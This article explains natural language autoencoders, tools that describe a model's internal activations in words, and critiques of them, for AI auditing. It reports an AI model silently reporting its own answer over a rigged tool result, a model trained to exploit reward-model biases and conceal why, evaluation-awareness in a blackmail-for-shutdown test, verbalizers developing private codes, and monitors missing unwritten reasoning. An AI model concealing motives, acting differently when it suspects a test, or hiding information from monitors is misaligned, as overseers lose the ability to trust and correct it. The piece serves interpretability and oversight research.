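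An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text by describing what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of training steps adding roughly the same amount.

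### What the reconstruction score rewards

In the example of the car that stops for rain, an observer can get approval by outputting "red light" every time. To see how reconstruction changes this, suppose the driving model's activation is (1, 0) when the car stops for rain and (0, 1) when it stops for a red light in dry weather. The table shows the best FVE any reconstructor could reach with each of three sets of descriptions.

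| Description of the stop for rain | Description of the stop for a red light | Best possible FVE | True descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red light" | "red light" | 0 | 50% |
| "rain" | "red light" | 1 | 100% |
| "red light" | "rain" | 1 | 0% |

The reconstructor can't tell the two stops apart if their descriptions are identical, so the convenient answer gets no credit. The score doesn't depend on any passenger's opinion or on whether a description is true of the outside world, the standard that led earlier observers to guess a person's country from their name. But the last row scores as well as the second, because the reconstructor can learn that "red light" means rain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or its meaning to relate to the activation.

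The summaries at the start of training give the verbalizer's words their ordinary meaning, and a penalty then keeps its writing close to that starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. Another model writes the summaries by guessing, from the text alone, what the target might be computing, so they don't give the verbalizer any facts about the target's reasoning.

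A description can also score well by copying the input, since a reconstructor that knows the text can recompute much of the activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the method on Qwen3-8B. They also trained a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. Scores from different targets are not strictly comparable, but an FVE in the range of the Claude NLAs does not require any insight into the target. The Claude descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, but they cannot reproduce all of it, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer.

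Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. Changing the activation and watching the output would distinguish the true account from the false one.

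Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, and its results illustrate the difference. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, and Chalnev took the high figure mainly as proof that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

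### Looking for hidden codes

Feature selectors can pass an answer to their predictor through their choice of pixels, and a verbalizer could do the same through its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. These changes should have destroyed any information hidden in word order or spelling.

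Rewriting the description to make it coherent and shortening it to two or three sentences did much more damage than the other changes, and that damage may have grown late in training. The researchers do not count this as clear evidence of a code, because both changes also remove content, including claims that contradict each other.

These tests can detect a code that depends on an explanation's wording, but not one that depends on its stated content. If "red light" has come to mean rain, a French translation will still mention a red light, and a reconstructor that can process French will still return the activation for rain. To detect such a code, a tester has to know what the activation represents.

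*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did this with small models and texts made from templates, so every correct detail was known. A claim counted as grounded if changing it made the reconstruction worse. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false claims that the reconstruction depended on. For the coded details, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a detail that the target model had not yet processed.

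Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer, much as EVAL-X replaces a selector's own predictor. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Codes that appear in toy models may not appear in large ones, which start with much better English. But developers of large NLAs could also use the swap, which tests for codes that paraphrase and translation miss.

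### False claims and how to read around them

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the target has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract and check the descriptions' claims about the text, and found that the rate of false ones stayed roughly flat during training, while writing quality declined steadily. In a typical error, the text came from Korean historical records, and the description named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention.

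Statements about the theme of a text were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and most false statements were at least related to the subject. When the researchers compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text, statements that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's auditors therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to a specific claim when it recurs.

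Recurrence is a limited check because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all. A systematic error could therefore recur as easily as a correct reading. The patterns also come only from statements about the input, which readers can check against the text. It is unknown whether they hold for statements about the target's reasoning.

The reconstructor helps somewhat in telling true statements from false ones. Deleting a true statement from a description generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false statement hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor a weak verifier because the trend is noisy. Šekrst and Geld think it measures closeness rather than truth. In their view, a false statement near the subject moves the rebuilt activation to nearly the right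 place, and true statements are the closest on average. They add that if the objective favoured truth, the rate of false statements should have fallen with training.

Dingeto tested a released NLA for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights by changing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time. The descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, but only 1.6% to 4.2% of the claims affected the reconstruction, depending on the threshold. Dingeto treats this range as a lower bound because, when an activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Probes also had trouble finding specific facts in the activations, which suggests that the verbalizer was often adding details that the activations did not contain.

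To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly, using a judge model to compare descriptions with the text and with the target's likely continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA named two unrelated universities, while the one trained with the reward produced "academic event or presentation announcement" and "likely university setting". Using the reward only for 50 steps at the end of training made checkable claims considerably more accurate and increased vagueness only slightly, but it also made the NLA less sensitive to concepts they had inserted into the activations.

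The judge ignores anything it cannot check, including claims about the model's inner state, which are the claims auditors want from an NLA. This training therefore makes the NLA describe the text more accurately but does not directly test those claims.

Dingeto's own remedy trains the target alongside small linear predictors. The predictors learn to read chosen facts from the target's activations, and the target learns to keep those facts readable. In the toy models, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes could read the facts reliably, but a new verbalizer stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, though the control almost never did. The target's language modelling got only slightly worse, but the method has to train the target, which the observer design leaves frozen.

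### Replies in Russian and an ignored tool

Individual claims in NLA descriptions are unreliable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them with other methods. Two cases come from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

Early versions of that model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five transcripts, whose replies were in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. References to the reply's language appeared persistently and well before the reply, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

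The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of this.

This is probably the most useful published case, because the faulty data exist independently of the NLA's explanation. Their discovery confirms the hypothesis about how the habit arose. It is weaker evidence that the model held a belief about the user, because training on such data could also have taught the model to predict a language from small cues without representing the user at all.

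In the second case, a user told the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's result.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly features inside the model affect a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. When the model answered, that feature affected the output more than one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool. The graph is therefore separate evidence for the main account.

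The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. This is a reasonable reading of the timing, but the graph is about two competing numbers, so it cannot show whether "deception" was the right word.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

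Researchers can also edit a description and use the reconstructor to change the target. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the target:

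new activation = h + α × |h| × d ÷ |d|, where d = rebuilt from edited text − rebuilt from original text

α sets the strength of the change. When it was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the couplet, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method succeeded only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the target's activation outright with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on the older Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes.

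The word "mouse" appears in the edited text, so the change might have just made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's descriptions, and the resulting difference in activations led the model to give more odd numbers than a random change of the same kind did.

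Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as evidence that the description captures a belief that precedes the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld accept the causal link but not the word "belief", because adding the difference may work much like adding a sentence to the prompt. The activation could instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and the edit would have the same effect. The experiment is also fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

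### Whether the model suspects a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. If the model recognises a test, it may behave better than usual, and developers can see that it has recognised the test only if its text mentions it.

In one test, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to use the affair for blackmail and never called the situation a test in the transcript, but the NLA's description included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

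To measure such signs, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, had a grader model read the NLA's descriptions for those tokens, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary for a general audience, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for a standard set of programming problems and under 1% for conversations with real users.

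Nobody can look up what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved when the suspicion ought to:

- It was higher on evaluations than on ordinary use. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions the NLA flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
- Adding a direction linked to being tested to the model's activations raised it, and subtracting the direction lowered it.
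- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

All three results fit the idea that the NLA detects suspicion. They also fit Šekrst and Geld's simpler explanation, that the activation may represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format, which the verbalizer may then turn into a statement about being tested. Some flagged descriptions do little more than name the format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a format without concluding anything about who is watching.

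The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states in its response. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model stated suspicion, apparently because the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. Even tokens right next to the written suspicion had descriptions that did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how often the model thinks it is being tested.

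### Finding a hidden objective

The hardest test was an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 in which Anthropic had planted an objective. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal the reason. An AI agent could talk to the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of these behaviors, which was that the model was exploiting biases it had learned about.

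Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA's own training texts did not include the Oxford documents.

However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the information in those documents. Earlier observers in this situation answered from information in their own weights. The source hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to learn what information the target contains, since the activation and the copied weights both come from the target. But if the verbalizer recognised a strange recipe and supplied the explanation from its own weights, its description would not prove that the target was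 representing reward models at the time.

The result also depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers used one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have had such earlier work to guide the choice. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They also did not help agents that could search the first stage of the training data, where searching for "reward model" quickly found the documents.

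### What the descriptions add to the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on most of the tasks they used to track NLA training. Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that the target model would not give when asked. They had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, either from the text itself or from NLA descriptions of a few of the model's own activations. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking the questions.

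So the NLA revealed something that Qwen did not state from the text alone. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read only the text, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions. The verbalizer could also have inferred a writer's language from other information in the activation, in which case the verbalizer reached the conclusion and the target did not.

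Secret words are a cleaner test because the text does not contain them. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, NLAs trained only on four original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions across 12 fine-tuned versions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues described the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations and recovered the word for most of their models. Further training on such differences helped with models that the NLA had not been trained on.

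Results were weaker on the question that matters most for faithfulness, which is whether a description shows what caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the square caused the mistake or Qwen would have made it anyway. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the changes they tried to the method helped. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and similar tools predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than a reader with only the transcript.

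More training can make an NLA less useful. Scores on all the tests improved in the first 100 steps, but the scores for a book's period and for the method behind a mathematical answer later fell while reconstruction kept improving. A description has limited room, so training can replace details that interest an auditor with details that reduce reconstruction error more.

Mossing also helped develop the original method, and Bazzani worked in an Anthropic fellowship, so their work repeats the original on another model rather than replicating it independently. The critical papers by Dingeto and by Šekrst and Geld come from outside Anthropic.

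### An observer's honesty and its guesses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using an NLA rather than asking Claude whether a transcript came from a test. First, Claude might combine clues from the whole transcript that it had not combined while responding, whereas the verbalizer receives a single activation and so has less to reason from. Second, Claude might lie. The verbalizer is rewarded for describing the activation as fully as possible, so its description may include what Claude would conceal.

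The audit of the hidden objective gives some support to this second argument. The verbalizer was a copy of the altered Haiku, which had learned to conceal its motive, but after NLA training the verbalizer's descriptions often revealed that motive. Concealment lowers the verbalizer's reward whenever it makes the descriptions of two different activations alike.

That pressure is weaker when the concealed information makes up a smaller share of the activation. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained, and that part could include a dangerous intention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model cannot put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted hidden behaviour.

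They also acknowledge that the verbalizer, as a full language model, can infer more than the activation holds. The training objective does little to prevent this, because leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse but adding a plausible invention may not, as the flat rate of false claims suggests. An NLA therefore protects better against dishonesty in the target model than against the verbalizer's own guesses. If a description mentions a hidden motive, auditors have good reason to investigate, but the description doesn't prove that the motive exists, and a description that mentions no hidden motive doesn't rule one out.

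Šekrst and Geld object that outside checks are available mainly where they are least needed. Auditors can search training data for the cause of Russian replies, but if a model has a hidden aim that nobody planted, there is no record of it to compare with the description. This limit is serious, but an aim that affects behaviour should still have consequences that auditors can test by changing the situation.

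### The cost of reading a transcript

Training an NLA means training two full language models, first on summaries and then jointly. For Gemma-3-27B, joint training took a day and a half on 16 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using the trained NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and they rule out reading every token while a model is in training. Linear probes need almost no compute by comparison, but each one detects only a single thing chosen in advance.

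Describing only 50 tokens per response takes less compute, but it can miss a brief thought, as in the blackmail test. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With windows of 16 tokens, a transcript needs one-sixteenth as many descriptions. Whether this works depends on how long the relevant information persists. Secret words showed up mostly at the start of the model's turn, and averaging diluted them. When Qwen invented a result because a tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout the false passage, and widening the window made them easier to find until it was longer than the passage.

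Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in its audits despite these limits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a growing need for tools that read activations. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads its text has less to catch. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
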